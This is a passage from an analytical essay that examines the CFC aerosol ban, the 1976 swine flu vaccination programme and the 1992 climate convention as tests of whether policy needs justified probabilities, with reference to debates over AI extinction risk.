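Concern about CFCs had a partial precedent in 1970 and 1971, when scientists warned that nitrogen oxides from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). A federal study in 1975 found that chlorine from CFCs would be about six times as efficient as nitrogen oxides at destroying ozone. Atmospheric chemists therefore already took this kind of damage seriously, but they had no past cases from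 which to calculate how often an industrial chemical causes it.

### From boycott to regulation

In 1974, Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic and convenience sprays. They warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. CFC manufacturers questioned the science in full-page newspaper advertisements, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* reportedly suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

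President Ford's administration set up a task force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (IMOS), which reported in June 1975. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* records that the task force called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended that regulators begin drafting restrictions. The recommendation was conditional on the National Academy of Sciences confirming the task force's assessment. The task force thought restrictions could reasonably take effect by January 1978.

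Oregon acted before the federal government, passing a law in 1975 that banned the sale of CFC aerosols from March 1977. There were also boycotts and bans in Berkeley and Ann Arbor. The household products company SC Johnson broke with the rest of the industry by advertising sprays without CFCs, and Gillette and others followed. Andersen and colleagues say these firms advertised against CFC sprays so successfully that almost every American company had switched before the federal ban.

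The Academy published two reports on 13 September 1976. A panel of atmospheric scientists estimated how much ozone CFCs would destroy, and a separate committee considered the effects and what the government should do. The panel expected that continued releases at the 1973 rate would eventually reduce ozone by about 7%, and thought the true figure very probably lay between 2% and 20%. The committee concluded that selective regulation was "almost certain to be necessary at some time and to some degree", but advised the government to wait for up to two years while scientists reduced the uncertainty.

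The committee had a good case for waiting. It judged that a couple of years' delay would do little damage, and a rough calculation supports this. Willi and colleagues give atmospheric lifetimes of 52 and 102 years for the two CFCs most common in aerosols. If releases are steady, two years' worth makes up 2% to 4% of the eventual build-up. For an eventual loss of 7%, two more years of worldwide releases would therefore have added only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. During that time, the government would have learned more about whether it needed to act.

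The commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulated most of the products, announced within a month that he intended to phase out CFC propellants. Hoffmann and Klauder explain in *Fluorocarbons*, the agency's environmental impact statement, that he accepted the value of further study but thought delay was unjustified, given the risk and the "negligible benefit" of products that were mainly conveniences.

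The agencies began with warning labels. The FDA ordered them in April 1977 for foods, drugs and cosmetics. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) adopted a similar rule for household products, so that buyers could make "a conscious choice", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). CPSC had also granted a petition in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked for a ban.

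In May 1977, the CPSC announced a joint proposal with the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to remove CFCs from all but essential aerosols. It would affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans that Americans bought each year, and would eliminate about 60% of the country's CFC emissions. Most of the rest came from uses such as refrigerators and air conditioners, which the proposal did not cover.

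The FDA and EPA issued their final rules on 17 March 1978. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols by 15 October, and companies had to stop filling cans with them by 15 December. From 15 April 1979, nobody could ship the banned products between states, though shops could sell what they already had (EPA, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15*, 1978).

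This timetable gave the Academy's committee part of what it wanted. The first deadline fell just over two years after the committee's report, and the FDA promised to delay or withdraw the rule if new research undermined the case for it. Researchers therefore had the two years to do more work, but companies had to prepare for a ban in the meantime.

### The government's justification

The American Chemical Society objected that this was the first regulation based on an "unverified scientific projection" and called it "a very dangerous precedent". The FDA responded in its final rule, a copy of which is in *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), a folder of government papers from the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. The commissioner agreed that regulators should not respond to every prediction, but he thought this one was different because government, university and industry scientists had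 examined the models closely and tested several of their components. The law did not require him to wait until someone was hurt, and he judged that the available evidence established an "unreasonable risk of injury".

The FDA compared a harm that scientists expected, but whose size they were unsure of, with the small advantages of using CFCs in spray cans. It never converted "unreasonable risk" into a probability. It did estimate the number of extra skin cancers. In its environmental impact statement, the agency acknowledged that this estimate might be wrong by a factor of two to four, but argued that even such a rough figure could show whether the effect was important or trivial. The estimate covered only the common skin cancers, which are seldom fatal. The agency said it could not predict the number of cases or deaths from melanoma, the most dangerous kind. It also could not estimate the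 damage to crops, wildlife or the climate.

Critics of the rule raised several technical objections, some stronger than others. One critic argued that there would be no net loss of ozone, because a thinner layer would let through more ultraviolet light, which would make new ozone lower down. The FDA replied that this did happen, but that the models already included it and it replaced only part of the loss. Other critics pointed out that a satellite had measured four times as much ozone at an altitude of about 50 kilometres as the models calculated. The discrepancy was real, but it hardly affected the forecast of total loss because so little of the world's ozone is that high.

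A more serious weakness was that most of the models were one-dimensional. They treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column with average conditions, so they could not properly represent differences between the equator and the poles or between summer and winter. NASA's scientists did not expect such a model to match measurements of particular chemicals to better than a factor of two or three. They used it anyway because it could handle the chemistry in detail, and they expected no better general model in the near future.

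Some people asked the FDA to wait until instruments showed that ozone was declining. But ozone levels also vary naturally, so a small decline could go on for years before anyone could distinguish it from ordinary variation. By then the atmosphere would hold more CFCs, which would last for decades after production stopped. Waiting for more research would have done little harm if it lasted only two years, but waiting for measured damage might have let much of the damage happen before the government acted.

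The FDA's answer on consumer freedom bears most directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's political principle that the state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One commenter complained that a ban would take away consumers' "right to free choice". The commissioner agreed that choice was desirable, but replied that using CFCs also affected other people, who had an interest in not being exposed to extra ultraviolet light. He rejected a tax on CFC aerosols partly for the same reason, since it would let people who could pay more decide how much risk everyone had to bear.

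This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only the ban involves coercion. It doesn't settle how strong the evidence of harm must be, because almost any activity could conceivably hurt a stranger. The commissioner's argument worked because there was already substantial evidence for the mechanism.

### The changing forecast

Estimates of eventual ozone loss rose and fell for a decade. All the forecasts in the table assume that releases would continue at roughly mid-1970s rates.

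| Year | Organisation | Eventual loss of global ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | About 7%, probably between 2% and 20% |
| 1977 | NASA | 10.8% to 16.5% |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | About 16%, probably between 5% and 28% |
| 1982 | National Academy of Sciences | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | National Academy of Sciences | 2% to 4% |

The first large revision came while the Academy's panel was still writing its 1976 report. Early that year, Rowland and his colleagues realised that chlorine nitrate mattered more than they had thought. This compound forms when chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide, and it holds chlorine in a form that cannot attack ozone. Adding it to the models roughly halved the predicted ozone loss and delayed the report by several months. To his credit, Rowland helped to publicise the finding even though it weakened his own case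 for a ban.

A second revision almost cancelled the first. In 1977, new measurements showed that nitric oxide reacts with hydroperoxyl, a hydrogen compound, much faster than chemists had believed. The reaction produces hydroxyl, which releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so with the new rate the models predicted about twice as much ozone loss. The FDA cited the higher forecast as a further reason not to postpone its rule, which would have been harder to defend if the forecast had fallen.

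In an update that December, the Academy said that predicting further upheavals was like foreseeing the unforeseeable, but it thought they were becoming less likely. The forecasts then fell again as chemists corrected other reaction rates. Pielke notes that some members of Congress used the Academy's 1982 report to argue against regulating CFCs.

These estimates changed much less than estimates of the chance that microbes could grow on Mars, which varied by ten orders of magnitude. Every central estimate in the table lies within the range that the Academy gave in 1976. That wide range accurately reflected how much the forecast might change as chemists corrected the reactions they knew about, but it could not account for reactions that nobody had thought to include.

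### The Antarctic ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. No one had forecast such a drop. Antarctic stations had recorded unusually low levels since at least 1981, but Andersen and colleagues say that the scientists most involved in ozone policy were not watching those reports closely, because they had no reason to expect a problem there.

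The models had treated the important chemistry as reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, however, the stratosphere gets so cold that thin clouds form, and hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react on the surfaces of the cloud particles to produce chlorine gas. In spring, the returning sunlight splits this gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone very quickly. A further cycle, in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine, allows the destruction to continue without the loose oxygen atoms that the original pair of reactions needs.

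The forecast had been halved in 1976 because chlorine nitrate seemed to keep chlorine inactive. Over Antarctica, however, it stored chlorine that could be released all at once. Like the designers of the Bravo bomb, the modellers understood the main mechanism but left out something that greatly increased the effect.

The hole showed that the Academy's uncertainty ranges described only part of what could go wrong, though it did not strictly disprove the Academy's figures, which were for the eventual average ozone loss over the whole planet. Officials who had waited for the science to settle would have received their most reassuring forecast in 1984, the year before Farman and his colleagues published. The discovery later strengthened the case for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs, but it cannot justify the aerosol ban, because nobody knew about the hole in 1978.

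### Whether a sceptic can exempt the ban

Defenders of claim B have a good reply to this case. The forecast of ozone loss was a deductive estimate, calculated from a physical model that used measured reaction rates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of this kind for asteroid impacts. The Academy had endorsed the forecast and given a range, and even the American Chemical Society reported in its comment that individual chemists were concerned about the releases. If officials had a grounded estimate of harm, the ban cannot show that governments may restrict people without one.

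The reply applies to only part of the FDA's reasoning. The FDA conceded that unknown processes might make the ozone loss smaller than the lowest current estimate, or even mean that there was none. Nobody had a justified probability for that possibility, and the Academy's range did not provide one. The commissioner also relied on possible damage to the climate and to plants and animals, for which he had no numerical forecast. If he had required a probability for every step between a spray can and an injury, he could not have issued the rule.

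But claim B does not require a number for every link or every kind of harm. A fairly well-supported estimate of one serious harm might be enough, and the FDA had one for the common skin cancers. On the evidence available in 1978, the ozone case comes much closer to satisfying claim B than the 1946 ban on private plutonium or the Apollo quarantine. It is therefore a weak counterexample, even though the CFC ban was far more extensive than the quarantine or the pause in recombinant DNA research.

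A defender of claim B might also call the ban robust, meaning that it would have been worthwhile even if CFCs had been harmless. Pielke comes close to this when he describes it as part of a "no-regrets" approach that imposed little or no cost on businesses or consumers. But CPSC reported a less favorable forecast from EPA, in which the aerosol industry could lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save between $58 million and $240 million a year because sprays without CFCs were cheaper. The net effect would range from a loss of $209 million a year to a gain of $71 million a year.

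This comparison leaves out other disadvantages of the ban. The FDA expected it to eliminate about 1,700 jobs, and thought that some small firms that filled aerosol cans might close because they could not afford new equipment. Some customers preferred the old sprays and would have lost them for nothing if the theory was wrong. Two related chemicals that companies hoped to use as substitutes caused mutations in a bacterial test, and the main manufacturers advised against putting them in consumer aerosols until further tests showed that they were safe.

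People could use pumps, roll-ons or sprays with other propellants, and many companies had already switched. American sales of CFC propellants had fallen by about 40% before the final rule. The ban therefore cost less than it appears to have, but the rule itself also prevented fewer emissions than a comparison with 1973 would suggest. The policy was nearly robust, so its supporters needed only modest evidence of danger to justify the remaining cost.

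Exemptions for essential products limited the ban's drawbacks. To qualify, a product generally had to offer a substantial benefit unavailable without CFCs, have no technically feasible alternative, and either release an insignificant amount of CFCs or do enough good to justify the release. Asthma inhalers qualified, as did a migraine inhaler after its supporters showed that it worked as fast as an injection and could help patients too sick to keep a tablet down. The FDA rejected a dry shampoo for bedridden patients, although its maker had submitted a survey of nurses who liked it, because there were other ways to deliver the powder.

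The agencies postponed a decision on refrigeration, where the products were more useful and CFCs would have been harder to replace. A CFC molecule from a refrigerator does the same damage as one from a hair spray, so the estimated harm alone would not have justified treating the two so differently. The agencies accepted the existing evidence as sufficient for banning aerosols, but they wanted more before restricting refrigeration.

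## The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme

In autumn 1976, as the FDA announced its plan to phase out CFC propellants, other federal health officials were trying to vaccinate the whole country against a flu pandemic that never came. Pandemics are one of Tokson's examples, so the programme is an obvious test of his argument.

The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency at Harvard University, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician at Harvard's school of public health. Joseph Califano, who took over the Department of Health, Education and Welfare in January 1977, asked them what future officials could learn from the episode.

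### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in samples from him and three other soldiers. Investigators later raised the number of cases to 13, and antibody tests suggested that the virus had infected as many as 500 recruits. Richard Krause, who had just become head of the government's institute for infectious diseases, gives a lower figure of about 200 in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*. He says reports described the illness as mild apart from one or two deaths.

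Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 546,000 people in the United States, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. Hardly anyone under 50 would have had antibodies to the 1976 virus. Both of its surface proteins also differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic would follow any such change.

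Officials therefore had a reference class, which nobody had for lunar germs, but it was a poor one. Scientists had been able to isolate flu viruses only since the 1930s, and had clearly seen a new type start a pandemic just twice, in 1957 and 1968. A new type that infected a few people and died out might easily have escaped notice, so the record was biased towards those that spread. Neustadt and Fineberg cite a historical review that found ten definite pandemics and ten possible ones in 250 years. That gives a 4% to 8% chance of a pandemic in an average year, but it doesn't show how much the outbreak at Fort Dix raised the chance for 1976.

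The intervals between the definite pandemics had ranged from 10 to 49 years, but Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, wrote in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every 11 years and that the next was due around 1979. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes the same newspaper suggesting in 2005 that a pandemic might be due because 37 years had passed without one.

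There was also evidence that the virus might not spread. By early March nobody had found a case of swine flu passing from person to person outside Fort Dix, and even there that winter's ordinary flu, called Victoria, had become dominant.

### From private odds to "unknown"

The CDC's outside advisers on vaccination met on 10 March and agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should make enough vaccine for everyone. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, while Kilbourne thought one very likely. They later told Neustadt and Fineberg these figures, but did not discuss them at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgements and not as science.

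The advisers' doubts disappeared as the message moved up through the government.

| Date in 1976 | Speaker or writer | Chance of a swine flu pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most advisers, privately | 2% to 20% |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memo | "Strong possibility" |
| 15 March | James Dickson, a senior health official, to David Mathews, secretary of the department | "Unknown" |
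| 15 March | Mathews, to the White House budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 March | President Ford, to the public | "Very real possibility" |

Mathews was wrong to treat a possible pandemic as certain and to assume that it would be as deadly as the one in 1918. Few of the advisers expected it to be that deadly. The chance of a repeat of 1918 was the chance of a pandemic multiplied by the chance that it would be that severe. If both were 2%, the chance of a repeat was 1 in 2,500, which gives 400 expected deaths on Mathews' figure of a million. If both were 20%, the chance was 1 in 25, which gives 40,000.

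Mathews later explained that an "unknown" chance had to be greater than zero, and that this was enough to act on. He said no politician could tell voters after a disaster that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. Theodore Cooper, Ford's assistant secretary for health, also refused to give the president a number, though he once offered "one to 99", which could have meant a 1% chance or anything from 1% to 99%.

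Ford wanted to hear from scientists directly, so on 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead, and every hand went up. Nobody spoke when he asked for objections, though one of the experts later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was real. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

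### Making the vaccine without giving it

Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs and had to know within about two weeks whether to order more eggs. In his memo, Sencer used this deadline to ask for a single decision on both production and mass vaccination, although injections could not begin for months.

Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, favoured making the vaccine and planning how to distribute it, but thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million people. At the March meeting he asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered. In April he wrote to Sencer, recommending that vaccination wait for another outbreak.

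Sencer's main objection was that the virus could spread faster than people could be immunised. Air travellers could carry it across the country within days, while a vaccinated person needed about two weeks to develop immunity. The CDC expected a pandemic strain to become widespread in less than two months and a vaccination campaign to take two or three months. One of Sencer's colleagues also pointed out that it would look bad if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

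This was a serious argument, but the CDC had barely tested it. In a short staff study in June, the agency assumed that emergency clinics would close one day a week and that health departments would have to recruit and train many new workers after the virus reappeared. One state health commissioner told Neustadt and Fineberg that his state could have vaccinated everyone it could reach within six weeks. His claim was never tested either, so it is no more certain than the CDC's.

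Storage was cheap. The CDC estimated that refrigerating 160 million doses would cost about $240,000 a year, and thought the vaccine would probably keep for at least three years. The government would still have had to buy the vaccine, which accounted for most of the programme's budget, but it could have decided later whether to use it.

By late June the case for waiting was stronger. Nobody had found another outbreak, even in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was approaching its peak. Trials had also shown that one dose worked poorly for children, whom flu specialists regarded as the main spreaders. Sabin changed his mind and proposed training local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two if the virus returned. Sencer opposed the idea, state officials said their plans were too far advanced to change, and most of the advisers voted to continue.

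The choice between these precautions depended partly on the probability that the advisers had left out. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans. If the chance of another like it was 2%, the expected toll was 1,200 deaths, and if it was 20%, 12,000. Either figure was a good reason to make vaccine. But the case for vaccinating people immediately rested only on the additional deaths that would occur if officials waited, and they had to weigh those deaths against any harm from the vaccine.

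Stallones, another of the advisers, summed up the committee's reasoning in a table with four boxes, one for each combination of pandemic or no pandemic and programme or no programme. Avoidable harm appeared only in the box for a pandemic without a programme, so he thought the choice was clear. This reasoning resembles the maximin rule that Tokson recommends, and it works only if the vaccine is harmless.

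### Delays, side effects and suspension

Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers because they had no experience from which to estimate the cost of lawsuits over 200 million doses, so the manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine. Congress ended the deadlock in August by making the federal government responsible for claims, after an unexplained, deadly outbreak of pneumonia in Philadelphia had caused alarm. The illness turned out to be Legionnaires' disease, which is unrelated to flu.

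Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after receiving their injections, and nine states suspended vaccinations. Donald Millar, who ran the programme at the CDC, explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after vaccination. He would have done better to publish this reassuring figure before the deaths.

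In November doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal form of paralysis, in people who had been vaccinated. The head of the CDC's monitoring system had expected some neurological complications but did not know how common they would be. Officials decided they could not ask people to consent to a risk they were unable to state, and Cooper suspended the programme on 16 December. By then more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season.

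CDC data that the advisers reviewed by mid-January 1977 suggested that vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome about 11 times as likely. A vaccinated person's estimated risk was about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and about 1 in 2 million for death from it. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would be followed by about 380 cases, roughly 350 more than normal, and about 20 deaths. These were early estimates, and some of the CDC's advisers had at first doubted the link. The swine flu pandemic never came. Apart from one case in Missouri that investigators could not trace directly to pigs, the virus did not reappear in people that autumn.

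### Whether the decision was reasonable

The outcome doesn't prove that Ford was wrong in March. Most of the advisers expected no pandemic, so its absence was consistent with their estimates. If swine flu had killed as many people as the 1957 strain, few would now criticise him for a vaccine that killed about 20. Making the vaccine was a sensible precaution because waiting for proof could have left the country without a vaccine.

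Vaccinating healthy people in October is harder to defend, because the virus had not spread in the eight months since the CDC identified it. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that all-out action without clear evidence of danger was a mistake. They would have accepted a plan that started mass vaccination automatically after a second outbreak of a stated size. They wrote with hindsight, but Alexander had recommended much the same thing in April.

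Neustadt and Fineberg also thought officials should have argued openly about probabilities. If one expert says 2% and another says 20%, each has to explain why, and the discussion may reveal that one is thinking about how far the virus will spread and the other about how many people it will kill. Doctors disliked giving such numbers, especially in front of laymen. Some of the scientists gave estimates anonymously for an academic study later in 1976, but they resented having to. For officials who could not get numbers, Neustadt and Fineberg recommended a version of Alexander's question: what evidence would make the government change course, and to what?

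Another advantage of stating a probability is that it can be lowered as evidence comes in. Suppose Ford's advisers had told him in March that the chance of a pandemic was 10%, and that a pandemic strain would have a 70% chance of appearing somewhere else by September. With no other outbreak by September, the chance of a pandemic should have dropped to about 3% (0.03 ÷ 0.93). But in the summer Cooper was still telling Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, which gave Ford no reason to reconsider.

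Mathews thought that even a 2% risk would have forced politicians to act, which is a reason to doubt that numerical estimates would have changed the original decision. Such estimates might still have made it easier to choose storing the vaccine over vaccinating people immediately.

### A weak example for the critics

The programme is a weak counterexample to claim B, that restrictive policy needs a justified probability. Vaccination was voluntary, so a compulsory quarantine would have been a better test. Defenders of the claim could also call the programme a mistake, as many people did at the time. Tokson's general reference to pandemics therefore needs a better example than this programme, even though it is the best-known American one.

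The case is more awkward for claim A, that AI extinction probabilities should not inform policy, though only by analogy. The advisers' estimates were subjective and would not have met Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for justifying coercion. But keeping them private hid the fact that most of the experts thought a pandemic unlikely, and officials still relied on guesswork, replacing the estimates with a stronger guess of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Alexander reached the better policy without citing a probability, by asking what evidence would justify the next step.

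## The 1992 climate convention

President Ford's officials knew within a year that swine flu had not caused a pandemic. The diplomats who negotiated the first climate treaty expected to wait much longer for an answer, because their scientific advisers thought it would take a decade or more to show from observations that greenhouse gases were warming the planet.

Climate change is another field that Tokson cites. Negotiators adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York on 9 May 1992. Governments began signing it in Rio de Janeiro that June, and it came into force in March 1994, according to IIED's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*. Most of the scientific advice came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments had set up in 1988 to assess published research.

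### From carbon dioxide to warming

By 1990 scientists had accepted the basic mechanism of the greenhouse effect for decades. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide, water vapour and some other gases absorb part of this radiation and send some of it back down. John Tyndall measured the absorption in 1859, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Between the 18th century and 1990, people raised the carbon dioxide concentration by 26%, mostly by burning fossil fuels and clearing forests.

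In the IPCC's 1990 *Policymakers Summary*, scientists sorted their conclusions by how sure they were. They were "certain" that human emissions were adding to greenhouse gases and would warm the earth's surface on average, but they were much less sure by how much.

The usual measure is climate sensitivity, which is the eventual rise in the average global temperature if carbon dioxide doubles. The direct effect of a doubling is about 1.2°C. Warming then causes other changes, known as feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. If each degree of warming leads to a further fraction f of a degree, the total is:

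1.2°C ÷ (1 − f)

The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity runs from 1.5°C, the total when f is 0.2, to 4.5°C, the total when f is about 0.73. Clouds were the largest source of uncertainty, and could by themselves change the predicted warming by a factor of two.

The IPCC chose 2.5°C as its best estimate, although most models gave results close to 4°C. Newer models with more detailed clouds gave lower results, and the warming so far also suggested a lower figure. The scientists were reluctant to pick a single number, but they needed one to make forecasts. They expected the planet to warm by about 0.3°C a decade, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C, if governments did little to limit emissions. That would make it about 1°C warmer than in 1990 by 2025, and 3°C warmer before 2100.

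The warming forecast was the kind of deductive estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor accept, because it came from models based on the laws of physics. But the IPCC described the range around it as "a subjective assessment" of how the climate might respond. The range also left out some uncertainties, such as how much of the emitted gas would stay in the air. The planet has warmed by 0.2°C to 0.3°C a decade since 1990, which is towards the lower end of the range, partly because some greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the forecast assumed.

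### Detecting a change and finding its cause

Climate scientists distinguish between detecting a change and attributing it to a cause. *IPCC 1995 Scientific Assessment Highlights* (1997), a set of extracts, includes the panel's definitions of both. To detect a change, scientists show that it is highly unusual in a statistical sense, without giving a reason for it. To attribute it, they must establish cause and effect. A run of record temperatures might be enough for detection but not for attribution, because a brighter sun could have caused it.

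In 1990 the thermometer record showed that the world had warmed by 0.3°C to 0.6°C over about a century. In *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations*, a chapter of the 1990 report, Wigley and Barnett compared detecting the warming that models predicted from greenhouse gases to picking out a signal from the noise of all other climate variation. Random weather, smoothed out by the slow response of the oceans, could by itself produce a trend of up to 0.3°C in a century. The observed warming might therefore be largely natural, or natural cooling might have hidden half of a 1°C greenhouse warming.

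This ambiguity made the record a poor guide to climate sensitivity. The observed warming implied a sensitivity of 1°C to 2°C if other influences had cancelled out over the century, but it could be more than 4°C if they had cooled the planet.

Wigley and Barnett recommended identifying the cause of the warming by the fingerprint method, in which scientists look for a pattern of changes that only greenhouse gases would produce. For example, a brighter sun should warm both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, but extra carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere. In an early test, Barnett compared a model's predicted pattern of temperatures with the observed one and found almost no similarity.

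Wigley and Barnett did not count this against the theory, because the models were crude and nobody had yet run a realistic one with the actual history of emissions. That was reasonable, but the same limitations meant that the observations had not yet tested the theory severely.

They also estimated how long an answer might take. They supposed that all the warming so far could be natural, and that another 0.5°C would leave greenhouse gases as the only possible explanation. That would happen in 2002 with the fastest warming they considered plausible, and in 2047 with the slowest. Better methods would probably give an answer sooner. The IPCC told policymakers that "unequivocal detection", which in its strict sense included finding the cause, was unlikely for a decade or more. It added that by then the world would be committed to considerably more warming.

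The IPCC reported progress sooner than that. Its 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* has the heading "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." By then modellers had included sulphate particles from burning fuel, which reflect sunlight and cool some regions, and their predicted patterns matched observations better. "Discernible" is much weaker than "unequivocal", so the finding did not contradict the 1990 forecast. The panel also warned that the signal was still emerging from natural variability and that it could not yet say how large the human influence was.

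Governments had adopted the convention three years before this finding. Like the American agencies that banned CFC aerosols, they acted on a mechanism before anyone had clearly observed its effects.

### What governments promised

The United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (1992) includes the full text of the convention. The convention gives no probability for catastrophe or any other outcome. In the preamble, the parties acknowledge "many uncertainties" about the timing, size and regional pattern of climate change, much as the IPCC had done.

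Article 2 sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The parties did not define "dangerous" or name a level. They agreed only that the level should be reached within a time frame that lets ecosystems adapt, does not threaten food production and allows sustainable economic development.

Article 3.3 is a version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" should not postpone precautions because they lack "full scientific certainty", though the precautions should be cost-effective.

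This clause is compatible with claim B, that restrictive policy needs a justified probability. Someone who holds claim B does not require full certainty, and might accept restrictions based on a well-supported 20% chance of serious harm. Article 3.3 rules out only the extreme position that governments must wait until nobody has any doubt, and does not specify how much evidence is enough.

In Article 4.1 all parties promised to publish inventories of their emissions, support research and draw up national programmes on climate change. Article 4.2 also required developed countries to adopt policies to limit their emissions and report on those policies, "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels". In a separate paragraph, the parties recognised that returning to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help. The duties to adopt and report on policies were binding,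 but no country had to reach a particular emissions level by a particular date.

The vagueness was deliberate. The European Community had wanted a firm target, and the United States had refused one. The negotiators also had a precedent in the treaties on CFCs, in which governments had signed a general agreement first and added limits later. Article 4.2 required the parties to review at their first meeting whether their commitments were adequate. They met in Berlin in 1995, decided the commitments were inadequate, and began negotiating binding limits.

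Even if every developed country had returned to its 1990 emissions, the parties would not have achieved the objective in Article 2. The IPCC had calculated that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require immediately cutting human emissions by more than 60%. If emissions of every greenhouse gas stayed at 1990 levels, the planet would still warm by about 0.2°C a decade for the first few decades.

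The IPCC had also described possible disasters. A large part of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground far below sea level and holds enough ice to raise the world's seas by about five metres. The panel thought a major outflow of ice in the next century was "not likely" but gave no probability. It also warned that the climate might produce surprises like the ozone hole. A government following maximin, the rule Tokson recommends, would have had to take such possibilities much more seriously than the negotiators did.

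### A treaty that a sceptic can accept

The convention hardly tests claim B because it placed no specific restriction on anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept research funding and compulsory disclosure, and the national inventories are compulsory disclosure by governments instead of private firms.

The rest of the convention fits their idea of a robust policy fairly well. The parties noted that various actions on climate change could be "justified economically in their own right". Insulating a building, for example, saves fuel whether or not carbon dioxide is dangerous. Returning to 1990 emissions could have been expensive for a growing economy, but governments could miss that target without penalty. The United States missed it, with emissions in 2000 more than 10% above their 1990 level.

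The convention also shows that a robust policy can still be inadequate. It would help even if the risk was high, as Englander wanted, because it set up regular reporting and a way to negotiate limits. But a world heading for the top of the IPCC's range would have needed much more.

Tokson could find better examples in national policy. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, all before the IPCC found a discernible human influence on climate. These taxes imposed costs on people and firms. A defender of claim B could answer that a tax leaves people free to choose and that governments need revenue anyway. If a carbon tax replaces another tax, it may be worth having even when the climate risk is small. The Nordic taxes are therefore stronger evidence than the convention, but still not very strong.

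### Asking the experts

After governments adopted the convention, researchers used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting subjective probabilities, to find out what specialists believed about climate change. The National Defense University in Washington had already used two panels of experts in the 1970s to forecast the climate up to 2000. Stewart and Glantz, in *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting*, pointed out that policymakers had apparently read the study although nobody had critically reviewed how it collected and analysed the experts' judgements.

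Morgan and Keith (1995), in *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, interviewed 16 American climate scientists one at a time. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program (2008) notes in a draft report that private interviews let experts state extreme views without the social pressure of a group. The scientists who raised their hands for President Ford in 1976 did so in front of one another.

Morgan and Keith asked each scientist for a full probability distribution for climate sensitivity. All but one gave central estimates in or near the IPCC's range. The exception was very confident in an estimate of about 0.3°C. They also asked how 15 years of research, at a billion dollars a year, would change the scientists' uncertainty. Most saw a chance of roughly 10% to 40% that they would end up considerably less certain. These answers weaken the case for governments to wait until research has settled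 the matter.

The effect of clouds remained the largest source of uncertainty about future warming, according to all 14 leading climate scientists interviewed by Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010).

Subjective probabilities may also be the wrong way to express what some scientists know. Millner, Calel and colleagues tested this with climate scientists in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty* and found that some of the scientists' beliefs about climate sensitivity did not fit any set of probabilities. If that happens in a field with detailed physical models, we have more reason to doubt a precise probability of human extinction from AI.

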